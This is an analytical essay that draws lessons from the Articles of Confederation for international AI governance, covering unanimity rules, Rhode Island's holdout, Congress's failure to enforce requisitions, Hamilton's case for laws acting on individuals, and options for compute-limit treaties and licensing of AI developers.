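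The legislature's letter was partly an excuse, since the legislature could have asked the voters to elect delegates. The legislature was also divided: the lower house voted to send delegates and the upper house refused, according to the 1787 *Letter from Certain Citizens of Rhode Island to the Federal Convention* (Teaching American History), written by Rhode Islanders who wanted a stronger Congress. But the legislature had described Article XIII correctly, and its claim that only the people could replace a constitution was close to the reason the Philadelphia delegates gave for using elected conventions.

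The change is probably best described as eleven states leaving one union and forming another. They had no right to do this under the Articles, but they imposed the new Constitution only on states that ratified it. All thirteen had ratified by 1790, so no state was left with a claim to the old arrangement.

### Rhode Island gives way

It is harder to say whether all thirteen states consented. Rhode Island put the Constitution to a popular vote in March 1788. Supporters boycotted the vote, and about nine in ten of those who voted rejected the Constitution. Many opponents feared federal taxes and wanted to protect the paper money the state had issued to pay off its war debt. The state's Quakers objected to the Constitution's protection of the slave trade.

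In September 1789 Rhode Island's governor wrote to the Senate and House of "the eleven United States of America", as if his state were a neighbouring country. *American State Papers* titles the letter *Rhode Island Desires to Maintain Friendly Relations with the United States*. Congress began to treat the state as a neighbouring country too. On 18 May 1790 the Senate passed a bill that would have banned trade with Rhode Island and demanded money from it towards the old debts. Eleven days later, before the House had acted, a convention at Newport ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32.

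The threat was mild in that the United States did not propose to invade, and any country may decide whom to trade with. Modern treaty law draws a similar line, since the Vienna Convention of 1969 voids a treaty that a state accepted under threat of force but does not treat economic pressure the same way. But the Articles had promised Rhode Island's citizens free commerce with the other states for ever, and those states were now threatening to withhold it. The margin was only two votes, so the threat very probably decided the result.

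North Carolina had more freedom to choose. Its first convention declined to ratify without a bill of rights. Congress proposed one in September 1789, and a second convention ratified in November. Under Article VII, a state could still win concessions by holding out, but it could no longer stop the other states from adopting the Constitution.

### Consensus in AI bodies

No AI body has a rule as strict as Article XIII for everything it does, but several prefer or require general agreement:

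| Body | How it decides | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Majority, or two-thirds on important questions; often adopts AI resolutions by consensus | Member | Member |
| G7 | Consensus, with no formal voting rule | Member | Not a member |
| OECD | Mutual agreement; a member that abstains does not block the rest | Member | Not a member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Consensus, then two-thirds of those present and voting | Not a member | Member |

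The UN could outvote a holdout in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The UN's Global Dialogue does not need a voting rule. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes the Dialogue's work as exchanging practices and building common approaches. The lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) finds that the current UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty.

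The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a milder unanimity rule. If a member abstains, the decision still applies to the others, whereas under the Articles an abstention had the same effect as a refusal. The OECD also hosts the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose members include the United States but not China (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*). Under the plan for the present partnership (OECD, 2024), a new country can join only if all existing members agree. If that rule still applies, any one of more than forty governments could keep China out.

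In China's new organisation, an absent country makes it easier to pass a measure, whereas an absent state in Congress made it harder. Two-thirds of the organisation's members make a quorum, and if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, which makes the quorum 25. If only 25 attend and all of them vote, 17 countries, fewer than half the membership, can carry a decision. For the original 29 signatories the figure is 14. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 rounds up to 14.)

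A right to vote may make little difference if members do not use it. The World Trade Organization also allows votes when consensus fails, but its members almost never hold them. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* describes each of the 166 members as having a veto. Members of the Chinese-led organisation could also come to avoid voting.

Requiring consensus tends to strip clauses from a text. Suppose a draft has ten clauses and twenty governments must accept each one. If each government has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to any given clause, a clause has a 36 per cent chance of surviving, and on average between three and four of the ten remain. In practice, a clause that requires a government to admit inspectors or give up a planned data centre attracts more objections than one praising cooperation, so the demanding clauses are the most likely to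 be dropped. Negotiators who expect this may not propose them.

Between 1781 and 1783, Congress weakened its proposed impost by adding a time limit and giving up its own collectors. The new version won over Rhode Island but lost New York's support. Concessions to one holdout do not guarantee agreement, because another may object to something else.

One argument for consensus is that a government that has accepted every clause has less reason to ignore the result. The OECD cites its consensus-based approach as one reason for its members' strong commitment to its standards, most of which are not legally binding. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because governments that can block a standard tend to approve only what they were willing to do anyway. Consensus is also not the only cause of weak language. The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration did so voluntarily and needed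 nobody else's consent, but their text has no penalties or deadlines.

### Going ahead with a willing group

Many treaties use a lawful version of the rule in Article VII of the Constitution. They take effect once a set number of countries have ratified, and bind only those countries. The agreement on China's AI organisation needs three ratifications. A low number lets a body start quickly, but Magliveras warns that this one could begin work with hardly any members if the other signatories are slow to ratify.

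When a problem is concentrated in a few countries, negotiators can require those countries to join before anyone is bound. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, decided not to ratify. That left 64 per cent, including Russia's 17, so Russia alone could keep the treaty from taking effect, just as any one of the thirteen states could block an amendment to the Articles. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

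The same calculation gives a worse result for computing power. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, China 15 and everyone else 10. A treaty that took effect once its members held 80 per cent could start without China but not without the United States. At 90 per cent, either country could block it. To prevent either from blocking the treaty alone, the threshold would have to be 25 per cent or lower, and the treaty could then take effect with three-quarters of the capacity outside it.

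In 1788, the nine states that ratified the Constitution could tax their own citizens, raise an army and trade freely among themselves whether or not Rhode Island took part. Most of the benefits of union went to its members. A compute limit is different because it is meant to prevent the development of dangerous systems anywhere, and it does little if the only countries that follow it were not going to build such systems.

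The number of members can therefore be misleading. SESEC cites an estimate that the 37 members of the Chinese-led organisation cover nearly half the world's territory and population, but notes that most have limited technical capabilities.

Other voting rules might persuade the leading powers to join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* summarises several options, including votes weighted by country and systems in which groups of similar states approve a measure separately. An AI body could, for instance, require a majority of all members and a majority of those with large data centres. That would reassure the leading powers that smaller countries could not outvote them, but it would nearly give each leading power a veto.

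### A constitutional convention for AI

Guerreschi and Savio's plan for a global charter is the most direct attempt to copy how the United States got around the unanimity rule. Seven countries could start the charter, and 65 per cent of the participants could bring it into force. The United States and China could join at any point, on equal terms or with somewhat more voting power than the others. The plan would also create a public-private consortium to build the most capable safe AI and shared digital infrastructure.

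The proposal has an advantage over a process that needs general consent, because no single government could stop the first seven from meeting. Countries that wanted a strong text could also write one before reluctant countries joined. The 65 per cent threshold is close to the nine-thirteenths, or 69 per cent, that Article VII of the Constitution required for ratification.

But the 65 per cent is a share of whichever countries take part, so if only seven did, five could bring the charter into force. The eleven states that had ratified by the end of 1788 included all the largest and held most of the union's people and wealth. They also drew on legal authority that seven governments would lack, because Congress had called the Philadelphia convention, even though the delegates exceeded their instructions.

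Holdouts from an AI agreement could also put more pressure on the members than the members could put on them. Rhode Island was a small state that depended on trade with the union around it. A group of small and medium-sized countries would depend on the United States and China for chips, cloud services and advanced models, and could do little to pressure either by excluding it. Guerreschi and Savio argue that even without the two powers, the members would gain leverage over trade and safety rules and would keep an alternative open for the future. That is plausible for a large group with rich consumers, which could set safety conditions for AI products sold in its markets. But those conditions would not apply to a model that a company trained and used internally in another country.

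The planned consortium does not solve this problem and might add to it. To compete at the frontier without the United States and China, its members would have to pool much of the remaining tenth of the world's largest AI supercomputers and then build many more. If they succeeded, the world would have another frontier AI developer, and American and Chinese developers would be as free as before to train larger models.

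## Congress without force: why it could not compel a state

Because the states never amended the Articles, Congress had only its existing powers to use against states that did not pay. The Board of Treasury sent their governors reminders and warnings, and Congress sent resolutions and circular letters. In a May 1780 letter quoted in *Coercive Powers Amendment* (Ruppert, 2015), George Washington wrote that one state met a requisition, another neglected it and a third did half of what Congress had asked.

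Congress did once withhold federal certificates from a state. In September 1786 William Ellery, who ran the federal loan office in Rhode Island, stopped issuing the certificates, called indents, because the state's paper-money laws had defeated the purpose of the requisitions. Congress approved his decision in October, according to the editors' notes to *To John Adams from John Jay, 1 November 1786*. But the loss fell on federal creditors living in Rhode Island, and the legislators who had passed the laws lost nothing.

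### Two plans to use force

The proposals to let Congress use force against the states date from the worst years of the war. On 10 October 1780 the New York assembly proposed that whenever a state fell short in men, money or provisions, Congress should order the commander in chief to march the army into that state and make it supply the rest. A convention at Hartford endorsed the plan in November but limited it to 1780 and 1781.

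James Warren of Massachusetts objected that the soldiers would extract their own pay and supplies "by the point of the Bayonet". An army that had gone unpaid for months would, in effect, decide how much each town could afford. John Witherspoon, a New Jersey delegate, said he would never vote for the plan. Congress gave it to a committee of five, where James Madison supported it but the others outvoted him.

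On 6 March 1781, five days after the Articles came into force, Congress appointed Madison and two others to work out how it could carry its decisions into effect. Their draft amendment, dated 16 March, is mostly in Madison's handwriting. In the preamble, they claimed that Congress already had an implied power to enforce the Articles, because Article XIII obliged the states to abide by its determinations. But a state could dispute an implied power, and the committee thought a free constitution should make the penalties for neglecting a duty clear in advance.

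Under the draft, Congress could use force by land and sea against a state in default. It could seize the ships and goods of the state or any of its citizens, and cut off the state's trade with its neighbours and foreign countries until it complied or paid compensation. Madison expected Congress to need very little force. He told Thomas Jefferson that most states were situated so that "two or three vessels of force" acting against their trade would make them obey.

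In May Congress referred the draft to a grand committee with one member from each state. In July that committee replaced it with two much milder requests. It asked the states to let Congress impose embargoes in wartime, for up to sixty days and only on all the states at once. It also asked them to set aside the taxes they raised for Congress and have their collectors pay the money directly to a federal receiver. The second request involved no force, and it might have prevented the mixing of state and federal taxes that the Board of Treasury complained of in 1786. The states never adopted either request.

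Ruppert attributes the amendment's failure to the states' attachment to their own authority and to anger at the army, which had been taking food, wagons and horses from citizens in exchange for certificates of doubtful value. Madison's letter to Jefferson suggests another reason. He wanted coercion because some states could pay and would not, while others, including Virginia, were exhausted. Ruppert takes the first group to be the New England states, whose delegates could easily guess that the navy would be stopping their states' ships. The amendment needed the consent of every state not in enemy hands, so any state Madison hoped to coerce could veto it.

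### Shays' Rebellion

In August 1786 indebted farmers in central and western Massachusetts began closing the courts by force. Daniel Shays, a former captain in the Continental army, became their best-known leader. Governor James Bowdoin called out the militia, but many of the men sympathised with the farmers and refused to muster. Congress had a direct interest because it kept weapons in an arsenal at Springfield, in the middle of the disturbances. Henry Knox, the secretary at war, explained in *Gen. Henry Knox to Continental Congress, Oct. 18th, 1786* that the arsenal had no adequate guard because the insurgents at Springfield had agreed to disperse only if the militia general there sent his own men home too.

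Two days later Congress voted to add 1,340 men to its army, bringing it to 2,040. It then called on the states for 530,000 dollars in specie to support the troops, due by 1 June 1787. Congress's *Report of the Committee Regarding Intelligence of the Hostile Intentions of the Indians* attributed the increase to a threatened war with the Shawnee and other nations in the west. A secret report, presented the next day, gave a second reason, that federal troops were necessary to stop the insurgents in Massachusetts.

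Jóhannesson's *Securing the State* calls the Indian war a pretext, and Madison told Congress the following February that the war had "masked" the enlargement of the army. The danger in the west was real, however, since an expedition from Kentucky had destroyed several Shawnee villages that autumn. Congress had a legal reason to keep quiet about Massachusetts. The Articles did not mention uprisings within a state, so Article II left such uprisings to the state.

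The plan depended heavily on Massachusetts, the state in trouble. Congress asked it for 660 of the 1,340 men and $79,288, although its government could neither muster its militia nor pay for an army. Fewer than 100 men enlisted in the enlarged federal force, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*. The states did not send the money either, and Congress was afraid to arm soldiers whose loyalty might depend on wages it could not pay.

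Massachusetts suppressed the rebellion itself, with money from Boston merchants. Pencak, in *Political Cultures in Conflict*, reports that the state borrowed £6,000 from them for an expedition under General Benjamin Lincoln, while Dougherty (2000), in *Reacting to Rebellion*, describes the merchants' money as donations. At the Massachusetts rate of six shillings to the dollar, £6,000 was 20,000 dollars, about a quarter of what Congress had just asked the state to pay. On 25 January 1787, before Lincoln's force of about 3,000 arrived, troops under another Massachusetts general fired cannon at Shays's men outside the arsenal and killed four. Lincoln surprised the rest in their camp at Petersham on 4 February.

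Cain and Dougherty found that the states could have afforded a national army. They blame the failure to raise one on voluntary requisitions in general rather than on anything peculiar to the Articles. All the other states would have suffered if the revolt had spread, but they could leave the cost to Massachusetts. The merchants paid because they had property and unpaid debts at stake nearby and could not wait. This worked out well for the states that had paid nothing, but it depended on Massachusetts having rich citizens frightened enough to pay.

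Even this small victory left a political problem. Massachusetts temporarily barred the rebels from voting, and Lincoln warned Bowdoin that people without representation would obey only from fear of a permanent military force. Voters removed Bowdoin that spring, and his successor pardoned nearly everyone still under sentence. Congress would have had more trouble making peace with a state it had invaded, because its people could not have voted Congress out.

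### The broken peace treaty

Congress also could not make the states keep promises it had made abroad, including the one to British creditors in the peace treaty. In March 1786 John Adams, the American minister in London, sent home a list of British merchants' grievances. Several states had barred creditors from collecting interest. Virginia had let debtors settle their debts by paying the state treasury instead of the lender. In Pennsylvania, lawyers were afraid to sue on behalf of British clients. The merchants also complained about New York's Trespass Act, which let owners sue people who had used their property behind British lines.

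Loyalists also had trouble claiming property and debts. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society, Britain's consul general complained that officials had in some cases refused them copies of the public records they needed for their claims.

Britain was breaking the treaty too. Article 7 required it to withdraw its garrisons from American territory "with all convenient Speed", but it still held a line of forts near the Canadian border. In December 1785, Adams formally asked Britain to give them up. The foreign secretary, the Marquis of Carmarthen, conceded in his reply, *To John Adams from the Marquis of Carmarthen, 28 February 1786*, that the article clearly required withdrawal. But he enclosed a list of the merchants' grievances and wrote that Britain would carry out every article once America showed it meant to fulfil its part.

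Jay, the foreign secretary of Congress, investigated the British complaints and found them largely justified. He told Adams that at least one state had been violating the treaty every day since it took effect. He recommended that Adams frankly admit the American breaches, while holding Britain to Article 7 and claiming compensation for the enslaved people and property that its forces had carried away.

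In March 1787 Congress declared that state legislatures had no right to interpret a national treaty and recommended that they repeal every law that conflicted with it. Congress followed with a circular letter in April. Carmarthen told Adams that the resolutions did Congress great honour, but Britain kept the forts until 1796.

Each government could truthfully cite the other's breach, so neither had to comply first. Britain also profited from the fur trade that the forts protected, and might have stayed whatever the states did. Congress could not find out, because it could not make the states comply and see whether Britain then left. A government that signed an AI agreement and then failed to control its own developers would give its rivals the same excuse, whether or not they had ever meant to comply.

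### Hamilton's argument for laws that act on individuals

Alexander Hamilton drew a general argument from this experience in two newspaper essays of December 1787. Writing as Publius in *The Federalist 15*, he said the great defect of the Articles was that Congress made rules for states as bodies instead of for the people in them. He argued that a law needs a penalty, which a government can inflict only through courts or arms. Courts can punish individuals, but if a state ignores a court's sentence, only an army can carry it out. On this argument, a union that makes rules for governments must either go to war over a breach or leave it unpunished.

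In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton argued that Congress would need a large standing army to wage war on a defaulting state, and that the states would have to pay for it. Several states would usually be in default at once, and they would have reason to defend one another. A large state could win over its neighbours by warning of a threat to their common liberty, or look for help abroad. Hamilton thought the first such war would probably end the union.

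In Federalist No. 16, Alexander Hamilton thought that states that had paid were unlikely to go to war against those that had not. They would see the others go unpunished and stop paying too, until "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". Congress would also struggle to decide when force was fair, because a state that did not want to pay could always say it was unable to. Whichever party controlled Congress could then excuse its friends and punish its opponents.

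Hamilton's remedy was a federal government whose laws applied directly to citizens and whose courts enforced them. He anticipated the objection that a hostile state could still obstruct federal law, so that force would again be needed. In reply, he distinguished failing to comply from actively resisting. A legislature could defeat a requisition by doing nothing, or by passing a tax it knew would not work, and its voters might hardly notice. But a state would have to act openly to defeat a federal law that already applied to individuals, and it would need its judges and its people to cooperate.

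Madison had reached much the same view in April 1787 in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. He wrote that without sanctions and coercion the Articles were a treaty of friendship, commerce and alliance between independent states. He blamed the omission on the drafters' "mistaken confidence" in the honour and good sense of the legislatures. Madison gave more attention than Hamilton to why states that meant well might still default. He argued that any general measure burdens some members more than others, and that each member tends to exaggerate its own share and sometimes imagines unfairness that does not exist. If the members doubt one another, none might comply, even if all would have been willing.

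By 1787 Madison had also lost faith in his 1781 plan. On 31 May he told the Philadelphia convention that using force against a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. The delegates put aside a clause that would have allowed it.

Opponents of the Constitution replied that the new government would need soldiers too, an objection Hamilton addressed in *The Federalist 27*. They were partly right, since in 1794 the federal government called out nearly 13,000 militia against people in western Pennsylvania who refused to pay a tax on whiskey. But that army marched against individuals rather than a state, and it included Pennsylvania's militia. The treaty debts support Hamilton more clearly. Once the Constitution made treaties binding on judges, a British creditor could sue an American debtor in federal court, and in 1796 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ware v. Hylton* that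 the peace treaty overrode Virginia's wartime law.

### The Anti-Federalist alternative

Many Anti-Federalists accepted that Congress needed some remedy for default, but wanted the states to have the first chance to pay. In February 1788 the Massachusetts convention ratified the Constitution and recommended amendments. One would have let Congress levy direct taxes only if import duties and excises fell short, and only after it had sent each state a requisition for its share. If a state did not pay, Congress could collect that share from the state's inhabitants, with interest at 6 per cent a year. Conventions in Virginia, New York and other states asked for something similar.

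Supporters of leaving taxation to the states argued that a state legislature knew better than a distant Congress what its people could bear and which taxes would hurt them least. They also feared that if Congress could tax anything from the outset, it would gradually take over the states' revenue and leave their governments with little to do.

The proposal is a serious answer to Hamilton because it punishes default without an army. If a legislature did nothing, federal collectors would step in, so it could no longer block the tax by inaction. Most legislatures would probably have preferred to raise the money themselves. Congress had considered a change of this kind before the Philadelphia convention met. *Proposals to Alter the Articles of Confederation* describes a grand committee of 1786 that drafted seven new articles, with particular attention to collecting taxes, but Congress never sent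 them to the states.

Delay was the main weakness of letting Congress appoint assessors and collectors only after a state had defaulted. Congress made its levy of August 1786 payable in January 1787. Under this arrangement, it might have waited until 1788 for the money, which would be far too late in a war. The collectors would also arrive in states whose legislatures had just declined to tax, perhaps for good reason.

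The first House of Representatives rejected the amendment in 1789, so no one tested it in full. Congress tried something similar in 1813, when it laid a direct tax of 3 million dollars and offered a discount of up to 15 per cent to states that paid their own shares. Several accepted, and federal collectors taxed the inhabitants of the rest. This suggests that Congress could have kept giving states the first chance to pay, at least once it had its own collectors to fall back on.

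### How far the argument applies to treaties

Hamilton saw nothing absurd in a league of independent nations if a treaty defined its purposes precisely, settled the time, place and quantity in advance, and left nothing to later discretion. He objected to a common council that could keep making new demands on governments. A treaty that set a numerical compute limit would be closer to the kind of league he accepted than to a requisition. But he did not expect even precise treaties to last once they conflicted with a party's immediate interest, and he cited the European alliances of the early eighteenth century, which governments broke almost as soon as they formed them.

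Hamilton's view that only arms can compel a government is most convincing when the government is powerful. A coalition is unlikely to send soldiers to shut down a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. If such a country broke a compute limit, the others would be more inclined to copy it than to fight it, as he predicted of the states.

As a general rule, though, his choice between courts and armies leaves out economic pressure, which is much stronger than a written request but much milder than war. Madison's draft of 1781 already contained the idea. Refusing to trade with a state would have stopped well short of war, although seizing its ships would have come close. The Senate's 1790 bill against trade with Rhode Island suggests that such pressure can work.

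Under the Articles each state controlled its own ports, so the states could have ignored a trade ban as they could any other demand, and a merchant in Connecticut could have profited by trading with Rhode Island while others stayed away. By 1790 federal officers ran the customs houses. Economic pressure became practical once Congress could apply it through officials who dealt directly with merchants, which partly supports Hamilton.

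Modern governments already have such officials. Without any central force, each government can use its customs service and export licences against a country that breaks an agreement, for example by restricting its supply of AI chips. But governments still have to persuade one another to bear the cost, because a country that cuts off trade loses business, while every party to the agreement benefits if the pressure works. Pressure is also weakest against the largest economies, where most frontier AI development takes place.

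### Rules for governments and rules for developers

An agreement among governments does not by itself bind a company that trains AI models. Each government has to pass a law, or use one it already has, before a regulator can inspect the company or a court can fine it. The agreement therefore passes through national legislatures, as requisitions passed through the states. Two other arrangements would address developers more directly:

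| Arrangement | Who owes the duty | Who can hold them to account | How it can fail quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments promise to regulate | Governments, to one another; developers, under national law | Other governments; national regulators and courts | A legislature passes a weak law or none |
| Companies sign for themselves | The companies that signed | Customers, investors and the press; courts where a law covers the promise | A company rewrites its policy |
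| An international body licenses developers | Developers, to the body | The body, if national courts enforce its decisions | A host government is slow to act on violations |

When governments promise to regulate, a company that exceeds the agreed limit may have broken no law. If its government set the legal threshold too high or gave the regulator too few staff, the government is at fault. Only other governments can complain under the agreement, and they may find the failure hard to prove. The government can point to a statute and say it has done its part, as a state legislature could when it had voted a tax but not collected it.

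Company pledges such as the Seoul commitments avoid this problem because the organisation making the promise also decides whether to start a training run. But Hamilton's remedy required both rules for individuals and courts to enforce them, and the pledges supply only the rules. A company that breaks a pledge may lose customers or staff, and a regulator may act if the company misled consumers or if a law such as California's SB 53 covers its safety framework. Otherwise nobody can hold the company to its pledge, and the pledges do not cover developers that never signed.

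Direct licensing comes closest to what Hamilton wanted. The international body could refuse a licence, set conditions on a training run or withdraw permission, all without accusing the developer's government of anything. A company is also easier to punish than a country, since it has bank accounts, contracts and officers whom a court can fine.

A licence matters only if somebody stops those who train without one. An international body would have no police, so it would rely on national courts to freeze accounts or order a shutdown. The European Union shows that this can work. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and national authorities enforce such fines through their own legal procedures. But the member states accepted that system over decades of shared lawmaking,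 and the United States and China have not accepted anything similar.

Hamilton's distinction between omission and resistance is still a good reason to prefer licensing where governments will agree to it. If national law already made the body's decisions enforceable, a government that wanted to protect a favoured company would have to turn inspectors away or tell its courts to disregard a ruling. Other governments would notice either step sooner than they would a weak regulation.

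The Anti-Federalists' proposal suggests a compromise that governments might accept more readily. National regulators would license developers first, and the international body would step in only where a regulator had failed to act. The International Criminal Court similarly takes cases only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to pursue them genuinely. For AI, the delay could be a serious problem because a training run might finish before the body established that the regulator had failed. The treaty could reduce that risk by setting short deadlines and treating a regulator's silence as a failure to act.

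None of these arrangements would separate the developer from the state if a government trained frontier models in its own military or intelligence laboratories. The government would be both the party to the agreement and the developer bound by it, and its own courts would be unlikely to shut the project down. Other governments could respond only with protest, economic pressure or force.

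## How the American union differed from a treaty among sovereign states

Americans in the 1780s disagreed about whether the Articles were a treaty or the constitution of a weak nation, and historians and lawyers still do. If they were a treaty, the states' record of meeting requisitions is a direct guide to how well countries might comply with an AI agreement. The comparison needs more care if they were a constitution.

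### A league or an unfinished government

The case for calling the union a league rests mainly on Article II, in which each state kept its sovereignty. *The International Law Origins of American Federalism* (Bellia and Clark, 2020) adds that "state" was a term from the law of nations, as people then called international law, and implied the full rights of an independent power. Madison also compared the Articles to a treaty in 1787. But when he made the comparison at the Philadelphia convention, the other delegates were sceptical, as the historian Jack Rakove reports in AEI's *The American Revolution and the Constitution*.

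Hendrickson (2003), in *Peace Pact*, stresses how seriously the framers took the possibility of war between the states. At the end of the convention, Benjamin Franklin said that America's enemies expected the states to separate and end up "cutting one another's throats". The title refers to the Constitution rather than the Articles, but states that needed a pact to keep them from fighting one another were not simply provinces of one country. *The International Dimension of the Federal Constitution* (2014), a survey of this kind of work, finds that Hendrickson has influenced historians of the founding less than historians of the decades that followed.

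The argument that the union had a national government starts from what Congress did. Morris (1986) points out in *The Locus of Sovereignty In The Years Before the Constitution* that Congress had been acting for the American people for almost seven years before Article II took effect. According to an essay from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, Congress chartered a national bank in 1781 although the Articles gave it no power to create corporations. In July 1787 it passed the Northwest Ordinance, which set up a government for the territory north of the Ohio River. Abraham Lincoln told Congress in 1861 that the Union was older than the states and had created them, a stronger claim than most historians would make.

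The peace treaty of 1783 supports both readings. The historian Eliga Gould explains in AEI's *The American Revolution and America's Role in the World* that Article 1 recognised the former colonies as "free, sovereign and independent States", but the other nine articles treated the United States as a single power. Britain ceded the land as far as the Mississippi to the union as a whole, without mentioning Virginia or the other states that claimed parts of it.

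Green (2020) argues in *United/States* that the states and the union formed together and depended on each other, so neither came first. The colonies that broke with Britain coordinated their first constitutions with Congress. Even Rakove, whom Green counts among the writers who put the states first, describes how Massachusetts needed the assent of Congress in 1775 before it could restore legal government. Not all thirteen states had been separate colonies, since Delaware was the Lower Counties of Pennsylvania until the Revolution.

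Green's account fits the evidence best, because it explains how the Articles could both leave the states sovereign and forbid them to make treaties without Congress's permission.

Whether the Articles were a league or an unfinished government affects both the warning and the remedy they offer an AI body. If they were a league, requisitions show how sovereign members treat a duty that nobody enforces, and the Constitution shows that sovereign members can agree to enforcement. If they were an unfinished government, the shortfall in requisitions is more worrying, because the states already shared an army, a territory and some common rights. The remedy is also less encouraging, because Americans were completing a government they already had, and the United States and China have no common government to complete. On Green's account, too, the states had far more in common than the members of any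 AI agreement would, so the warning applies to AI more readily than the remedy does.

The Constitution's division of power between the states and the centre may still apply to AI agreements. In *Perfecting the Union*, which Law & Liberty reviews in *America's Federal Settlement*, the historian Max Edling argues that even the Constitution kept the union to its old purpose of managing relations between the states and with foreign powers. Edling compared the laws that Congress and the states passed, and found that the states went on regulating health, morals, education and most of the economy. If he is right, the states gave the centre real power over a few matters and kept control of the rest. Governments would do something similar if they let an international body license large training runs and nothing else. The Anti-Federalists did not believe such a boundary would hold, and the reviewer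 thinks later American history may have proved them right.

### Whether the Confederation failed

The historian Merrill Jensen thought the Confederation had worked better than its critics said. According to Bernstein (1986), in *Jensen, Merrill (1905–1980)*, Jensen saw the Articles as the natural result of the democratic ideas in the Declaration of Independence. He argued that the Federalists exaggerated the Articles' weaknesses because they wanted a constitution that would check democracy, and that most historians then repeated the exaggeration.

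Some economic evidence supports Jensen. Many farmers began to grow crops for the market, and in the 1780s Massachusetts alone chartered more corporations than existed in all of Europe, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Critical Period*. But Gould reports that income per person fell by as much as half in parts of the union. Worcester County, Massachusetts, with about 50,000 people, had 2,000 debt lawsuits in 1784. Both accounts can be true, since some people were investing while others could not pay their debts.

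Even a severe slump would not prove that the Articles caused it. In July 1783 Britain closed its West Indian islands to American ships, which deprived the states of their main pre-war source of coin. A Congress with power over trade could have retaliated, but Britain might have kept the islands closed anyway.

Jensen's argument is weaker on requisitions. The Treasury's payment records, which do not depend on Federalist pamphlets, show that Congress could not service its foreign debt. Complaints about the Articles also began before the campaign for the Constitution. Most Americans in the mid-1780s already thought the Articles were too weak, according to *The Confederation Period* by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution. The Confederation's best achievements, such as the peace treaty and the plan for the western lands, needed little money from the states after the war.

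### Advantages the states had

The states shared a language and most of their law, so legislators rarely had trouble understanding a requisition, even when they disputed it. Under Article IV, free inhabitants of one state had the rights of citizens when they travelled or traded in another. Each state also had to recognise the others' court records and return fugitives to the states they had fled. The encyclopedia entry *Articles of Confederation* describes these rules as the beginnings of dual citizenship.

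American and Chinese negotiators have had trouble agreeing on what to discuss. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), Hass, a former American official, calls the Biden administration's one official meeting with China on AI "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. An AI body should therefore expect more disputes over what its members have promised than Congress had under the Articles. A numerical limit would avoid some of these disputes, but the parties would still have to agree on what counts as a single training run.

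The states also shared a war and a debt, and their leaders would all have faced the consequences of defeat. In his contribution to a 1776 pamphlet for the British government, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that Britain's only war with the rebels was the kind that "offended justice wages against criminals". If Britain had won, governors could have been tried for treason whether or not their states had paid their quotas in full.

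The American states faced a common defeat in the war with Britain, and nobody in Congress could doubt the danger after the British army occupied Philadelphia. The leaders of AI companies and governments don't agree that they face a common defeat. Some expect an open race to end in disaster for everyone, while others expect to win it. The danger from a future AI model is also still a forecast, and a government can reject it when an agreement's limits become burdensome, which makes compliance less likely.

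Britain remained an adversary after 1783. It kept its forts and restricted American trade, yet the states' payments to Congress slowed. Foreign pressure short of invasion was apparently not enough to make the states pay, and AI incidents that do limited damage may likewise do little to make countries comply with a compute limit.

Some American leaders also served in both Congress and their state legislatures. Madison served in Congress for more than three years, until the limit on terms forced him out in 1783. He then spent three years in Virginia's legislature, where he knew from experience what Congress needed and could vote on whether to provide it. He tried to win the legislature's support for stronger federal powers, and returned to Congress in 1787.

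This advantage was limited because few legislators were like Madison. Rakove describes the typical state legislator as a political novice who served a year or two and went home. Politicians with national careers probably did more to bring about the Constitution than to get the states to pay their requisitions.

An AI body would have less of this kind of help. Hass and Edelman have taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has run for seven years. Its members are experts and former officials who can suggest ideas to both governments, but no American member can go on to serve in China's government and argue for compliance there, as Madison could in Virginia.

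If an AI body had to collect money and soldiers, all of these differences would be reasons to expect worse compliance than Congress got. But a compute limit would require countries to hold back rather than contribute, and a few of its features could make it easier to keep.

### Where a compute limit could be easier to keep

Members have more reason to contribute when there are fewer of them. In the earlier example of thirteen equal states, each dollar a state paid produced $5 of benefit for the union, but the state got back only 38 cents. If only two equal members shared the same benefit, each would get back $2.50 per dollar and would have reason to pay whether or not the other did. In general, a self-interested member with no private benefit contributes when a dollar produces at least as many dollars of shared benefit as there are equal members, so the required benefit is $13 with thirteen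 members and $2 with two.

The same reasoning applies to the advantage a country gives up by holding back an AI project. The United States and China would each suffer a large part of any global disaster, so each has more reason to prevent one than a small country has. Each one's share is less than half, because the rest of the world would suffer too. If each received a quarter of the benefit, it would get back $1.25 for each dollar of advantage it gave up, so holding back would still be worthwhile.

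Having few important members also makes each one harder to replace. When Georgia defaulted on the levy of 1786, Congress lost about 1 per cent of the money. If the United States withdrew from an agreement to limit compute, about three-quarters of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers would be outside it.

A compute limit also requires members to refrain from an action, whereas a requisition required them to pay money. A legislature could default on a requisition by doing nothing, but a government that trains its own models would have to acquire chips, find a power supply and start a training run to break the limit. Each step requires a decision, and some leave traces. This advantage is smaller where private companies train the models, because a government can then let the limit fail by not regulating them.

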